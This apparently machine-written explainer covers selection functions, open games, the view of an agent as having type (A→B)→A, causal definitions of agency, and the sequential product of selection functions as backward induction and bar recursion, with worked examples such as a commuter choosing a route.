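# Selection functions, open games and categorical cybernetics as descriptions of what type of thing an agent is

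## Function types, games and the question of what type an agent has

In computer science, a function's type signature states what the function takes as input and what it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an explainer from 2022, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which share the signature ℝ→ℝ because both take a real number and return a real number. Since about 2018, several researchers have asked what type signature an agent has, meaning what it takes in and what it gives out. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a program.

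One answer is that an agent is a function that takes a map from its possible actions to their consequences and returns an action. Logicians and economists had by then spent most of a decade studying such functions, which they called selection functions. They had used them to rebuild parts of game theory without assuming that players maximise anything.

### Functions that take functions as input

For two sets X and R, X→R is the set of all functions from X to R. Suppose a commuter can get to work by train, bus or bicycle and cares about whether they arrive on time or late, so that X = {train, bus, bicycle} and R = {on time, late}. The first two columns of this table show one function p: X→R, which gives the outcome each choice would have this morning.

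| Action x | Outcome p(x) | Utility u(p(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| train | on time | 1 |
| bus | late | 0 |
| bicycle | on time | 1 |

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018) call such a function a context in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*. A context gives the outcome of each action, and on their account an agent who cares only about final outcomes needs to know nothing else about the situation. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible contexts here. If the train drivers strike tomorrow, "train" leads to "late" and the commuter faces another of the eight.

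The preferences a model can represent depend on what the modeller puts into R, the type of outcomes. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a flight. If the traveller cares only about the fare, the context is a function from flights to prices, but if they also mind changing planes, each outcome must be a pair consisting of a price and a number of stops.

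The commuter's way of choosing, as distinct from what she chooses today, has to yield an answer in each of the eight contexts. Each context is a function, so her way of choosing is a higher-order function, which here means one that takes a function as input. The definite integral and max are also higher-order functions, since each takes a function and returns a number. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013) starts from max and argmax. Given a function f: X→ℝ on a finite set X, max returns the highest value of f, so its type is (X→ℝ)→ℝ. Argmax returns an element of X where f reaches that value.

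The highest value is unique, but the place need not be. In the table the train and the bicycle both score 1. (With three actions and only two outcomes, at least two actions tie in every context.) One can let argmax pick any one of the tied actions, and its type is then (X→ℝ)→X. Or one can have it return all of them:

argmax(f) = {x ∈ X | f(x) ≥ f(x′) for all x′ ∈ X}

The type of argmax is then (X→ℝ)→P(X), where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. If u∘p means "first apply p, then u", then argmax(u∘p) = {train, bicycle} in the table. On an infinite set, argmax can be empty, because a function such as f(n) = n on the whole numbers has no highest value.

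A selection function generalises the maximisation of real-valued outcomes. It is any function ε that takes a context p: X→R, for any set R, and returns an action (single-valued) or a set of acceptable actions (multi-valued). In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva give the example of a driver who always buys the cheapest fuel. They point out that as prices change, the context changes and the driver stops at different petrol stations, but the selection function stays the same.

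The type allows many different selection functions. A multi-valued selection function for the commuter that always returns at least one action assigns one of the 7 non-empty subsets of X to each of the 8 contexts, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 of them. Exactly three come from maximising a utility function on {on time, late}: one for a commuter who prefers being on time, one for a commuter who prefers being late, and one for a commuter who does not care.

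Most of the others are silly, but some are sensible. Suppose she cycles whenever the bicycle will get her there on time, and otherwise takes anything that will. This morning the train and the bicycle would both get her there on time, and she accepts only the bicycle. Every utility function on these two outcomes must treat the train and the bicycle alike. A defender of utility functions will reply that R was too small and should have included the pleasure of cycling. One of the main disputes in the subject is over how good that reply is.

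### Utility, preference and equilibrium

A utility function u: R→ℝ assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The last column of the table uses u(on time) = 1 and u(late) = 0. An agent with this utility function accepts, in any context p, exactly the actions in argmax(u∘p). Only the order of the numbers matters here, so the commuter would make the same choices if 1 and 0 were replaced by 50 and −3. The size of the gaps matters only when actions lead to gambles instead of certain outcomes.

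A preference order underlies the numbers. It is a relation ⪰ on R, where r ⪰ s means that r is at least as good as s. It must usually be transitive: if r ⪰ s and s ⪰ t, then r ⪰ t. The order is total if it ranks every pair of outcomes, ties included, and partial if it may leave some pairs unranked. The traveller might have no view on whether an €80 flight with two stops is better or worse than a €150 direct one. This differs from indifference, because cutting the cheaper fare to €75 would make an indifferent traveller prefer that flight, but may well change nothing for one who has not ranked the two.

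Economists call a preference "rational" when it is total and transitive, and Hedges and colleagues write in their 2015 paper that a utility function can always represent such a preference. This is right for a finite set of outcomes, because we can number the outcomes from worst to best and give tied outcomes the same number. The converse also holds because real numbers are totally ordered, so no single utility function can represent a preference that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

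A total and transitive preference on an infinite set may have no utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* cites an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, the lexicographic preference, in which any increase in good 1, however small, outweighs any amount of good 2, and good 2 only breaks ties. If the goods come in continuous amounts, a utility function would have to give each level of good 1 its own interval of the number line to hold the ranking by good 2. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of good 1 and only countably many fractions.

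In a game, several agents choose and the outcome depends on all their choices. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the column player's choice is fixed at "cooperate", the row player faces an ordinary context in which cooperating leads to 2 and defecting leads to 3, so argmax returns {defect}. When it is fixed at "defect", cooperating leads to 0 and defecting leads to 1, so argmax again returns {defect}. A player's unilateral context is the context that player faces when everyone else's choices are fixed.

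A Nash equilibrium is a profile, meaning one choice for each player, in which every player's choice lies in the argmax of that player's unilateral context, so nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. The only equilibrium in the table is for both players to defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Some games have no such equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so in every profile the loser could have won by showing the other side. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

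This definition uses argmax only to turn a context into a set of acceptable actions. Any other multi-valued selection function could replace it, and Nardo makes this replacement in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*. In the same post, Nardo points out that the definition does not require the players to know that the others are rational, or to have beliefs of any kind. An economist may explain the players' good choices by their rationality, a biologist by natural selection, and an engineer by the training procedure that shaped a neural network.

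### What "the type signature of an agent" means

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) opens with the question "What's the type signature of an agent?" and uses "type signature" more broadly than a programmer would. Here the term covers an agent's parts and the kind of mathematical object that represents each one. It also covers what passes between those parts and between the agent and the world, and how the abstract description relates to the physical system that carries it out.

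An agent's goal could have any of several types. If a goal is a utility function, its type depends on what the function is defined over. Theorems about consistent betting use the outcomes of bets. AI researchers often use states of the world, or whole histories of states. On Wentworth's view, human goals seem to be about variables inside people's own models of the world. One can tell these types apart without knowing what anybody wants. For a commuter, "be on time" and "be late" are opposite goals of the same type, {on time, late}→ℝ. A goal that also depends on how she travels has a different type, even if she still wants to be on time.

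*Understanding Selection Theorems* discusses some imaginary floor-cleaning robots. One polishes a floor, then judges the room cleaner without polish, strips the polish off, and starts again. In the comments, a reader suggested that the cycle comes from what the robot's goal returns. The goal might map each state of the room to a preferred next state, which can lead the robot back to where it started. This cannot happen if the goal instead maps each state to a number that the robot tries to raise, because a number that rises at every step never returns to an earlier value.

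The same robot has a poor type of world model, consisting only of the current camera image. If someone holds a photograph of another room up to the camera, the robot behaves as though it were in that room. The same type would work well for an agent that plays Pac-Man, since the screen shows everything there is to know about the game. Another robot outputs English sentences instead of motor commands, so it says "pick up mop" but never picks up the mop.

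Writers disagree about whether an agent's type is a fact about the agent or a choice made by whoever describes it. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner asked what stops him from modelling people as having propositional beliefs on one occasion and probabilistic beliefs on another. Wentworth replied that the system limits the choice. For example, a single best estimate with a margin of error is a misleading summary of a distribution that has two separate peaks. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) lean towards treating the type as the describer's choice. In a footnote to *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, they attribute agency to the model that someone makes of a system, not to the system itself.

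The positions may be closer than they sound, because one can accept that people choose their descriptions and still hold that some descriptions fit a given system badly. But anyone who wants to prove that evolution or training produces agents of a certain type must at least be able to say what it would mean for a system not to fit that type.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest strand is proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. Escardó and Oliva (2010), in *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction*, showed that a technique logicians use to extract computations from proofs generalises backward induction, the method of solving a game by starting from the last move. Hedges extended the theory to simultaneous games in 2013. He then worked with Oliva and a group of economists to develop it into a higher-order theory of decisions and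 games, and their *Higher-Order Decision Theory* appeared in print in 2017. Between 2016 and 2018, Ghani and colleagues developed open games, which are pieces of games that can be joined to other pieces.

By September 2018 Scott Garrabrant had posted *(A → B) → A*, which calls that signature the type of agency. Two further strands date from 2021. One is the categorical cybernetics of Capucci and colleagues, a general mathematics of processes that interact in both directions with an environment and with a controller. The other is Wentworth's programme of selection theorems, results about what kinds of agent a selection process favours. The original line is still active, and Oliva gave a talk titled *Higher-Order Game Theory* in December 2025.

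The value of these formalisms depends partly on what they add to utility functions. The commuter who prefers to cycle has a selection function that no utility function on {on time, late} can match. But a utility function on a richer set of outcomes might easily represent her preference, and then the new formalism would be mostly a change of notation.

The other question is whether we can use these descriptions to state what selection pressure forces a system to become. For example, an employer who dismisses everyone who arrives late is selecting among the ways staff choose their route to work. Would only people who maximise a utility function remain, or would there be many other ways of choosing that the employer could never tell apart?

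## The view that an agent is a map from predictions to actions

The commuter takes the train because it will get her to work on time. In *(A → B) → A*, Scott Garrabrant proposes that acting for this kind of reason is what makes something an agent. If A is an action and B is a goal, A → B means that the action leads to the goal, and (A → B) → A means that this fact causes the action. Garrabrant also calls this "doing things on purpose", and warns that the post is a rant and contains type errors.

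Garrabrant asks readers to take the arrows first as causes, but also allows them to be functions. If they are functions, the agent receives a context and works out an action, as a single-valued selection function does (with A for X and B for R). As causes, the arrows describe what the action depends on, and the agent need not calculate anything. The inner A→B can be either the agent's prediction of what each action would do or what each action really would do.

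### Acting because of the consequences

In January 2020 John Wentworth worked out a version with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent invests between $0 and $1 and receives a payout that depends on the investment. The agent contains a model of this diagram, and the model causes the investment. The diagram has no loop because the investment depends on a model of the payout, not the payout itself.

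This agent behaves the same as a plain variable that happens to equal the most profitable investment, until somebody intervenes. If an experimenter fixes the payout at some amount regardless of the investment, the agent stops investing, since it can get the same payout without investing, while the plain variable stays where it was. On Wentworth's account, then, agents differ from other things only in what they would do under such interventions. He assumes that the agent's model is correct and changes when the world does.

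*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares and picks left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it picked with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of this, the probabilities of getting the cheese swap and the mouse goes left. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe does not change when the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent.

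A thermostat also fails the test, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer learns.

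The type alone does not exclude the rock, because a function that returns the same action in every context still has type (A→B)→A. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, run into the same problem with utility functions, because anything maximises a constant utility function. They therefore reserve "non-trivial agent" for something that also behaves differently in at least two contexts.

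Another difficulty with Kenton and colleagues' method is that it needs diagrams with extra variables for the mechanisms, such as the probability that the cheese is on the right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method no longer finds an agent if one draws the same situation without these variables, although the causal model is essentially the same.

Neither the causal reading nor this test requires an agent to contain predictions, but a theorem by Richens and Everitt, restated in *Math for AI safety* (2026), gives some reason to expect them. If a system does nearly as well as possible under each of a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. A thermostat needs no such model, because it only works while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

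Garrabrant later put the causal reading more boldly in *Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021), calling agency "time travel" because the consequence causes the action although the action comes first. The actual consequence cannot literally be the cause, since people act on mistaken predictions, and an investor who buys shares just before a crash did not buy them because of the crash. Garrabrant's solution is that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, which comes before the actual consequences. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021), Garrabrant describes the agent's model as an abstract version of the actual future. Judea Pearl's standard mathematics of causal diagrams is poorly suited to this, because a rough summary of an event is a function of the event, so the arrow would normally run from the event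 to the summary, but here the summary has to come first.

Game theorists already knew a milder version of the idea. A player chooses a move knowing how the rules and the other players will turn it into an outcome. Hedges (2015) calls this a "quite restricted form of backward-causality" in *The selection monad as a CPS translation*.

### Why the map must lose information

With three actions and two outcomes, the commuter has eight possible contexts but only three actions to choose from, so she must choose the same action in at least three contexts. Someone who sees only her action cannot always tell which context she faced.

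The same is true however many actions there are. Suppose she takes whatever will get her there on time, and write down one context in which she chooses each action:

| She chooses | Train | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | on time | late | late |
| bus | late | on time | late |
| bicycle | late | late | on time |

Changing every entry on the diagonal gives the context in which everything is late. This context differs from the first row in the train column, from the second in the bus column and from the third in the bicycle column, so it is not in the table. She still has to choose an action in it, and she also chooses that action in one of the contexts already listed. Georg Cantor used this argument to show that every set has more subsets than elements. It works even with infinitely many actions, provided that there are at least two outcomes, because it only needs a way to change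 each outcome into a different one.

Garrabrant gets the result from a more general theorem by William Lawvere. Suppose a table with one row for each action contained every function from A to B, and let g be any function from B to B. Applying g to each entry on the diagonal gives a function from A to B, so some row must contain it. The entry b where that row crosses the diagonal must satisfy b = g(b), so every g leaves some outcome unchanged. But the function that swaps "on time" and "late" changes both outcomes, so no such table exists.

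*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) proves that, for ordinary sets, a complete table exists only if there is exactly one outcome. If we count only some functions, such as continuous ones, a complete table can exist with more outcomes. An agent's contexts may be limited in a similar way. If the commuter only ever faces the three contexts in the table above, she responds differently to each, so her action reveals which one she faced.

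A commenter on Garrabrant's post thought that "lossy" made the result sound more important than it was. In their view, the theorem adds little to the fact that two different utility functions can have the same best action.

### Two agents who respond to each other

Garrabrant wants this loss of information because the players' actions in a game depend on each other in a cycle. Player 2's action determines player 1's context, so the game provides a function A₂→(A₁→U₁), where U₁ is the set of player 1's payoffs. Player 1 turns this context into an action in A₁, which determines player 2's context. Player 2 turns that context into an action in A₂, so player 2's action depends on itself. Garrabrant argues that this cycle makes sense only if the arrows lose information in some way that prevents a contradiction.

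The information loss that Cantor's argument guarantees is not enough to remove the contradiction. In matching pennies, each player has two actions and two outcomes, hence four contexts but only two responses, so both players lose information. Yet player 1 copies player 2, and player 2 does the opposite of player 1. If player 2 shows heads, player 1 shows heads, so player 2 shows tails.

In the prisoner's dilemma, information loss does help, because each player defects whatever the other does and so ignores the information that could have kept the cycle going. When each player has a single response to every context, the cycle is consistent if going round it once from some action leads back to that action, and such an action gives an equilibrium of the game. Garrabrant needs such an action to exist, and information loss alone does not guarantee that.

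*Saving Time* describes a harder case, in which two programs can read each other's code and each cooperates because it can prove that the other will. Garrabrant wants to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's, and suggests that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs.

### What an agent must already know

No single rule has type (A→B)→A for every set of actions A and every set of outcomes B, whereas "return the input unchanged" has type X→X for every set X. When A and B are both empty, there is still exactly one function from A to B, the empty function. Given that function, the rule would have to return an action, but A contains none.

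Suppose instead that the rule specifies one action, say the train, but contains no information about outcomes. It cannot distinguish "on time" from "late", so it treats every context as if all the actions led to the same outcome, and it always chooses the train. A rule that contains information about which outcomes are better but none about the actions cannot return a single action when two tie, because it has no way to distinguish them. (Multi-valued argmax avoids this by returning both.) So an agent of this type needs some information of its own, and it can respond to its context only if some of that information is about outcomes.

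Logicians can also read a type as a proposition, with → meaning "implies", and a program of that type as a proof. Under this reading, the type (A→B)→A appears in Peirce's law, ((A→B)→A)→A. The law holds in classical logic because if A were false, A→B would be true, since a false statement implies anything, and (A→B)→A would then make A true, which is a contradiction. Classically, then, the claim that an agent of this type exists implies no more than that some action exists. Constructive logic, in which a proof of A has to produce an A, does not accept the law. There, having (A→B)→A is weaker than having an action, because it produces one only after someone supplies a context of type A→B.

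Programmers can nevertheless add Peirce's law to a language as an operation, and *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008) explains how it runs. The operation gives the agent a fake context. As soon as the agent looks up what an action would lead to, the operation stops the agent and returns that action. If the agent never looks up an outcome, the operation returns the action the agent chooses. This turns an agent into an action without using any information about the world, but if the agent looks up any outcomes, the result is only the first action it happened to consider.

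### The outcome an agent predicts and the outcome it gets

An agent that chooses by the function k and predicts the context f takes the action k(f). It expects the outcome f(k(f)), but if the true context is t, it gets t(k(f)), as a reader pointed out in the replies to Garrabrant's post.

Suppose the commuter takes the first of train, bus and bicycle that she expects to be on time. She has not heard about the strike, so k(f) = train. She expects f(k(f)) = on time but gets t(k(f)) = late. If she had known about the strike, she would have cycled, and t(k(t)) = on time. She chooses the same way in both cases, so the difference between t(k(f)) and t(k(t)) is entirely due to her false prediction.

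The function that takes f to f(k(f)) has type (A→B)→B, and Escardó and Oliva call a function of this type a quantifier. This function is sometimes easier to know than k. Another reader gave the example of predicting that Garry Kasparov will win a chess match without knowing how he will do it.

### Whether gradient descent has this type

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks. It repeatedly makes a small change to the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Garrabrant suggests that gradient descent has roughly the type (∂X→∂ℝ)→∂X, while admitting that this is a stretch. The gradient is a function from small changes in the weights to small changes in the loss, and gradient descent converts that function into a change in the weights.

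The suggestion holds up well, provided we also specify how to measure the size of a change to the weights. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, argue that the textbook recipe of subtracting the gradient from the weights fails a "type check", because the gradient is a function on changes and not itself a change. They instead find, among all changes of size one, the change that the gradient maps to the highest number, and step in the opposite direction. Finding that change is an argmax, and hence a selection function. The gradient does not determine how to measure size, so gradient descent also needs knowledge from elsewhere, in this case about its actions.

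How much information about the gradient can be recovered from a step depends on how the step's size is measured. Suppose there are two weights and the gradient is (3, −4). If size is ordinary length, the step is (−3, 4), up to a scale factor, and one can recover the gradient from it. If size is the largest absolute entry, the step is (−7, 7), and a gradient of (2, −5) would produce the same step. The first case does not contradict Cantor's argument, because gradients are linear functions, which are only a small fraction of all functions from changes to numbers.

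The predicted and actual outcomes can also differ. For a single weight w with loss w², the gradient at w = 1 is 2, so a change of −3 should reduce the loss by 6. But it takes w to −2 and raises the loss from 1 to 4.

### Proposed amendments

Most predictions are uncertain. One way to allow for this is to replace B with ΔB, the set of probability distributions over outcomes, which gives (A→ΔB)→A. The mouse fits this type, since each direction gives it some chance of cheese. Another option is Δ(A→B)→A, where the agent assigns probabilities to whole contexts. To see the difference, suppose the commuter thinks that exactly one of the train and the bus will be on time, and that each is equally likely. Or suppose she thinks that either both will be on time or both will be late, with equal probability. In both cases, each has a 50% chance of being on time, so an agent of type (A→ΔB)→A must respond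 identically. But a commuter who hates finding out that the other choice would have been better might respond differently in the two cases.

None of these types describes where the prediction comes from. A proposal from December 2022 adds a second selection function to produce it. This function takes a rule that scores predictions against what the agent has observed, and returns a prediction. The original selection function turns that prediction into an action, and the result of the action feeds into the scoring rule for the next round.

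scottviteri (2022), in *REPL's*, makes a larger change and models agents on the read-eval-print loop, in which a computer reads a command, evaluates it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Here an agent consists of three functions. Read turns the state of the world into an observation, Eval uses the observation to update the agent's internal state, and Print turns the internal state into an action. The environment has the same form, with the agent's actions as its observations, and the two run in step.

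In the comments, Julian Schrittwieser asked how this differed from the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, and another reader objected that the agent could do unlimited computation in each step without penalty. The loop includes memory and repeated interaction, which (A→B)→A leaves out. But none of its three functions takes a context as input, and even a thermostat fits the description, since it reads the temperature, updates its state and switches the heater on or off. If an agent in this format acts because of what its action would bring about, that happens inside Eval and Print, and their types do not show it.

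## Selection functions and how they compute play in sequence

An agent of type (A→B)→A needs a context, but the type does not specify where it comes from. When agents move in sequence, part of the context comes from the other agents. In an example from Escardó and Oliva, a driver chooses a petrol station, and the station's owner then chooses which fuel the driver must buy. The driver wants to pay as little as possible, and the owner wants the driver to pay as much as possible. The driver can work out what each station would cost by applying the owner's selection function to the prices there.

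### Choices and the outcomes they reach

A selection function ε attains a quantifier φ: (X→R)→R if p(ε(p)) = φ(p) for every context p. This means the action ε picks always leads to the outcome φ returns. Max is a quantifier, and argmax attains it if we break ties so that argmax returns one action. If three stations charge €1.80, €1.70 and €1.75 a litre, min returns €1.70 and argmin returns the second station.

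The name "quantifier" comes from logic. If R = {true, false}, a context is a property that each element of X has or lacks. "There exists" takes a property and returns true if at least one element has it, so its type is (X→R)→R. A selection function for it is a witness-finder, which returns an element with the property if there is one and any element otherwise. Testing that element shows whether anything has the property. A commuter who chooses any option that will get her to work on time is a witness-finder for being on time, so if her choice makes her late, every other option would have too.

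"For all" also has a selection function, which picks a counterexample if there is one. Logicians call this the drinker paradox: in any pub there is somebody such that, if that person drinks, everybody drinks. That person is someone who does not drink, or anyone at all if everybody drinks.

Every selection function attains exactly one quantifier, but two selection functions that break ties differently may attain the same one. Some quantifiers have no selection function. For example, if the commuter's three routes take 20, 30 and 55 minutes, the average is 35, but no route takes 35 minutes. Averaging continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 does have a selection function, because every such function equals its average somewhere.

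### The sequential product

Let player 1 choose x from X using ε. Player 2 sees x and chooses y from Y using δ. A function q: X×Y→R gives the outcome of each play (x, y). The notation λy. q(x, y) means the function that takes y to q(x, y) while x stays fixed. Escardó and Oliva compute the play as follows:

1. After the move x, player 2 faces the context λy. q(x, y), so player 2's reply is b(x) = δ(λy. q(x, y)).
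2. The move x therefore leads to the outcome q(x, b(x)). This gives player 1 the context λx. q(x, b(x)), in which player 1 chooses a = ε(λx. q(x, b(x))).
3. The play is (a, b(a)).

The sequential product ε⊗δ is the function that takes q to (a, b(a)). Its type is (X×Y→R)→X×Y, so it is itself a selection function, which chooses whole plays. (Players who move at the same time need a different operation, because neither can reply to the other.)

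In this game, player 1 chooses L or R and player 2 replies with l or r. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

Each outcome is a pair of payoffs, and each player considers only their own. Suppose both maximise. After L, player 2 compares 1 with 0, so b(L) = l. After R, player 2 compares 2 with 3, so b(R) = r. Player 1's context then maps L to (3, 1) and R to (2, 3). Player 1 chooses L because 3 is more than 2, and the play is (L, l).

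If player 1 instead minimises their own payoff, player 2's selection function does not change, so b is the same and player 1 still chooses between (3, 1) and (2, 3). Player 1 now chooses R, and the play is (R, r). The minimiser gets 2, although the lowest payoff in the table is 0, because player 2 would not reply to L with r.

This is backward induction. We first work out what the last player would do in every position, then use those replies to work out what each of the previous player's moves would lead to, and so on back to the start. For a game with more rounds, we repeat the product, combining the first player's selection function with the product of all the later ones. If each player maximises their own payoff, the result is the sequence of moves played in a Nash equilibrium.

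The product gives the play of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is also best in positions that the play never reaches. Not every Nash equilibrium is like this. In the game above, player 2 could threaten to reply r whatever player 1 does. If player 1 believed this, L would give 0 and R would give 2, so player 1 would choose R and player 2 would get 3 instead of 1. Neither player could then gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But it is not subgame-perfect, because if player 1 chose L, player 2 would do worse by carrying out the threat. Such threats don't affect the product, because it computes b(L) only from the outcomes that can follow L.

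None of the three steps compares outcomes. Any comparison happens inside ε and δ, so the product works for any set R and any selection functions. The minimiser is a limited example of this generality, because minimising a payoff is the same as maximising its negative. The product also works for the commuter who cycles whenever the bicycle is on time, whose choices no utility function on {on time, late} describes.

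Combining two maximisers can produce something that is not a maximiser. If we rearrange the outcomes in the table so that L can lead to (3, 1) or (2, 3), and R to (0, 0) or (1, 2), player 2 chooses (2, 3) after L and (1, 2) after R. Player 1 therefore chooses L, and they end with (2, 3). With the same four outcomes in the original arrangement, they ended with (3, 1). A utility function that ranks either of these two outcomes above the other cannot describe what the pair does.

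The product can also search for solutions to puzzles by backtracking, in which a program tries a value and, if it fails, goes back to try another. For the formula "x and not y", each "player" sets one variable to true or false, and both use the witness-finder that tries true first. If x is true, setting y to true makes the formula false, so b(true) = false. The formula is then true, so the first player keeps x = true, and the product returns (true, false).

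Escardó and Oliva report that the method ran very efficiently in experiments, partly because it skips any variable whose value makes no difference. In the worst case it has to try every assignment, and a formula with 40 variables has about a trillion. They also used the product to find the shortest path through a network, and note that it is less efficient than Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method. The product therefore defines what the players would do, but a real player with limited time may be unable to compute it.

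### Selection functions as a monad

A monad is a standard way for programmers to chain computations that do more than return a value, such as computations that may fail or, here, computations that choose based on outcomes. A monad needs a way to treat a plain value as a computation and a way to pass one computation's result to the next.

A plain value x becomes the selection function that returns x in every context. Chaining combines a selection function ε on X with a selection function f(x) on Y for each x. Given a context p: Y→R, each f(x) would choose some y, and p gives the outcome of that y. These outcomes form a context on X, in which ε chooses an x, and f(x) then chooses the final y. The sequential product is the case where the result records both players' moves instead of only the last.

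Escardó and Oliva proved that selection functions obey the laws required of a monad, so the way we group players does not matter. With three players, we can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then put the first in front.

They also proved that if we care only about the final outcome, we can combine quantifiers instead. If φ and ψ are the quantifiers that ε and δ attain, the outcome of the game is φ(λx. ψ(λy. q(x, y))). For the driver, this is the lowest of the stations' highest prices.

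*Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory* (Bolt, 2019) explains why games of this kind are easy to join. Game theorists usually include the outcome function in the definition of a game, but these games take it as an input, so one can break the outcome function of a large game into outcome functions for its parts.

The basic product assumes that player 2 has the same moves available whatever player 1 does, which is false of chess and most other games. *Higher-order games with dependent types* (Escardó and Oliva, 2023) extends the theory to games where the available moves depend on earlier ones, and formalises the results in Agda, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

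### Games with no fixed last move

A game can have no maximum length even though every play ends. For example, player 1 might name a whole number n, after which exactly n more moves follow. Backward induction seems to need a last move to start from, so Escardó and Oliva treat each play of such a game as an infinite sequence of moves in which the moves after the end make no difference. They define the infinite product by an equation that sets it equal to the product of the first selection function with the infinite product of the rest.

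The equation defines each infinite product in terms of another one, but Escardó and Oliva proved that it has exactly one solution if the outcome function and the selection functions are continuous and the set R is discrete. A continuous function is roughly one that uses only a finite amount of information at a time. R is discrete if a finite amount of information is enough to identify an outcome. R can be the whole numbers, for example, but not the real numbers, because checking whether two real numbers are equal may require reading infinitely many decimal places. These conditions ensure that after finitely many moves, later players can't change the outcome.

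Their counterexample shows why R must be discrete. Each player picks a whole number, and the outcome is the infinite list of all these numbers, each increased by 1. Each player works out what the next player's entry in the list would be if they themselves picked 0, then picks that number. The first player's number must then be 1 more than the second player's reply, which must be 1 more than the third player's reply, and so on. The first player's number would have to be larger than every whole number, so the product does not exist.

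Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, write that game theory textbooks often contradict the result for infinite games. They quote Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, who write in their textbook that backward induction from the final date cannot find the subgame-perfect equilibria of a game with an infinite horizon. But the result does not cover the games where this matters most, such as a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever by two players who care about the discounted sum of their payoffs. Each further round can still change that sum, so no finite number of rounds settles the outcome.

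A second version of the product allows outcomes that are not discrete, such as real numbers. It adds a rule that assigns each outcome the number of moves that count, and the product stops once play passes that number.

### What the product does in proof theory

Mathematicians can often prove that something exists without being able to compute it. For example, every infinite sequence of whole numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), … has a smallest value, so there is an n such that f(n) ≤ f(m) for every m. A program that can only look up values of f cannot in general be sure it has found this n, because a smaller value might come later.

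A program can do something weaker. Given a function p that assigns a rival p(n) to each n, it can find an n with f(n) ≤ f(p(n)). The program starts at 0 and moves to the current number's rival whenever the rival has a smaller value of f. The value falls with every move, so the program stops after at most f(0) moves. It takes a function p and returns a number n, so it is a selection function.

Kurt Gödel's "dialectica" interpretation turns proofs into programs of this kind. In *A Game-Theoretic Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis*, Oliva and Powell (2012) explain how this works for countable choice, the step where a proof picks witnesses for infinitely many such claims at once. The product combines the selection functions for the claims into one sequence of witnesses, and a control function determines how many of the witnesses have to survive the challenge. Oliva and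 Powell used this method to extract a program from a proof of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem (every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence).

Clifford Spector had solved the same problem in 1962 with a technique called bar recursion, and so extended Gödel's consistency proof from arithmetic to analysis. Escardó and Oliva showed that bar recursion and the version of the product with a stopping rule are equivalent, in that each can be defined from the other by simple recursion. Bar recursion, which logicians had found hard to interpret, is therefore a way of computing good play in a sequential game.

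Spector's argument relied on the double-negation shift, which Escardó (2011), in *An amazingly versatile functional*, writes as ∀n ¬¬A(n) ⟹ ¬¬∀n A(n). This means that if none of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2), … can be refuted, then the claim that they all hold cannot be refuted either. Constructive logic does not prove this for infinitely many statements. The infinite product has a similar form if we read types as propositions, because it turns a selection function for each A(n) into one selection function for all of them together.

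### When players accept several moves

A single-valued selection function has to break ties, and how player 2 breaks a tie can determine what player 1 does. In the following game, player 2 gets 0 whatever happens.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Player 1 does better by choosing L if player 2 would reply to R with l, and by choosing R if player 2 would reply to R with r. The subgame-perfect plays are therefore (L, l), (L, r) and (R, r). The play (R, l) is excluded because a player 1 who correctly expected l would have chosen L.

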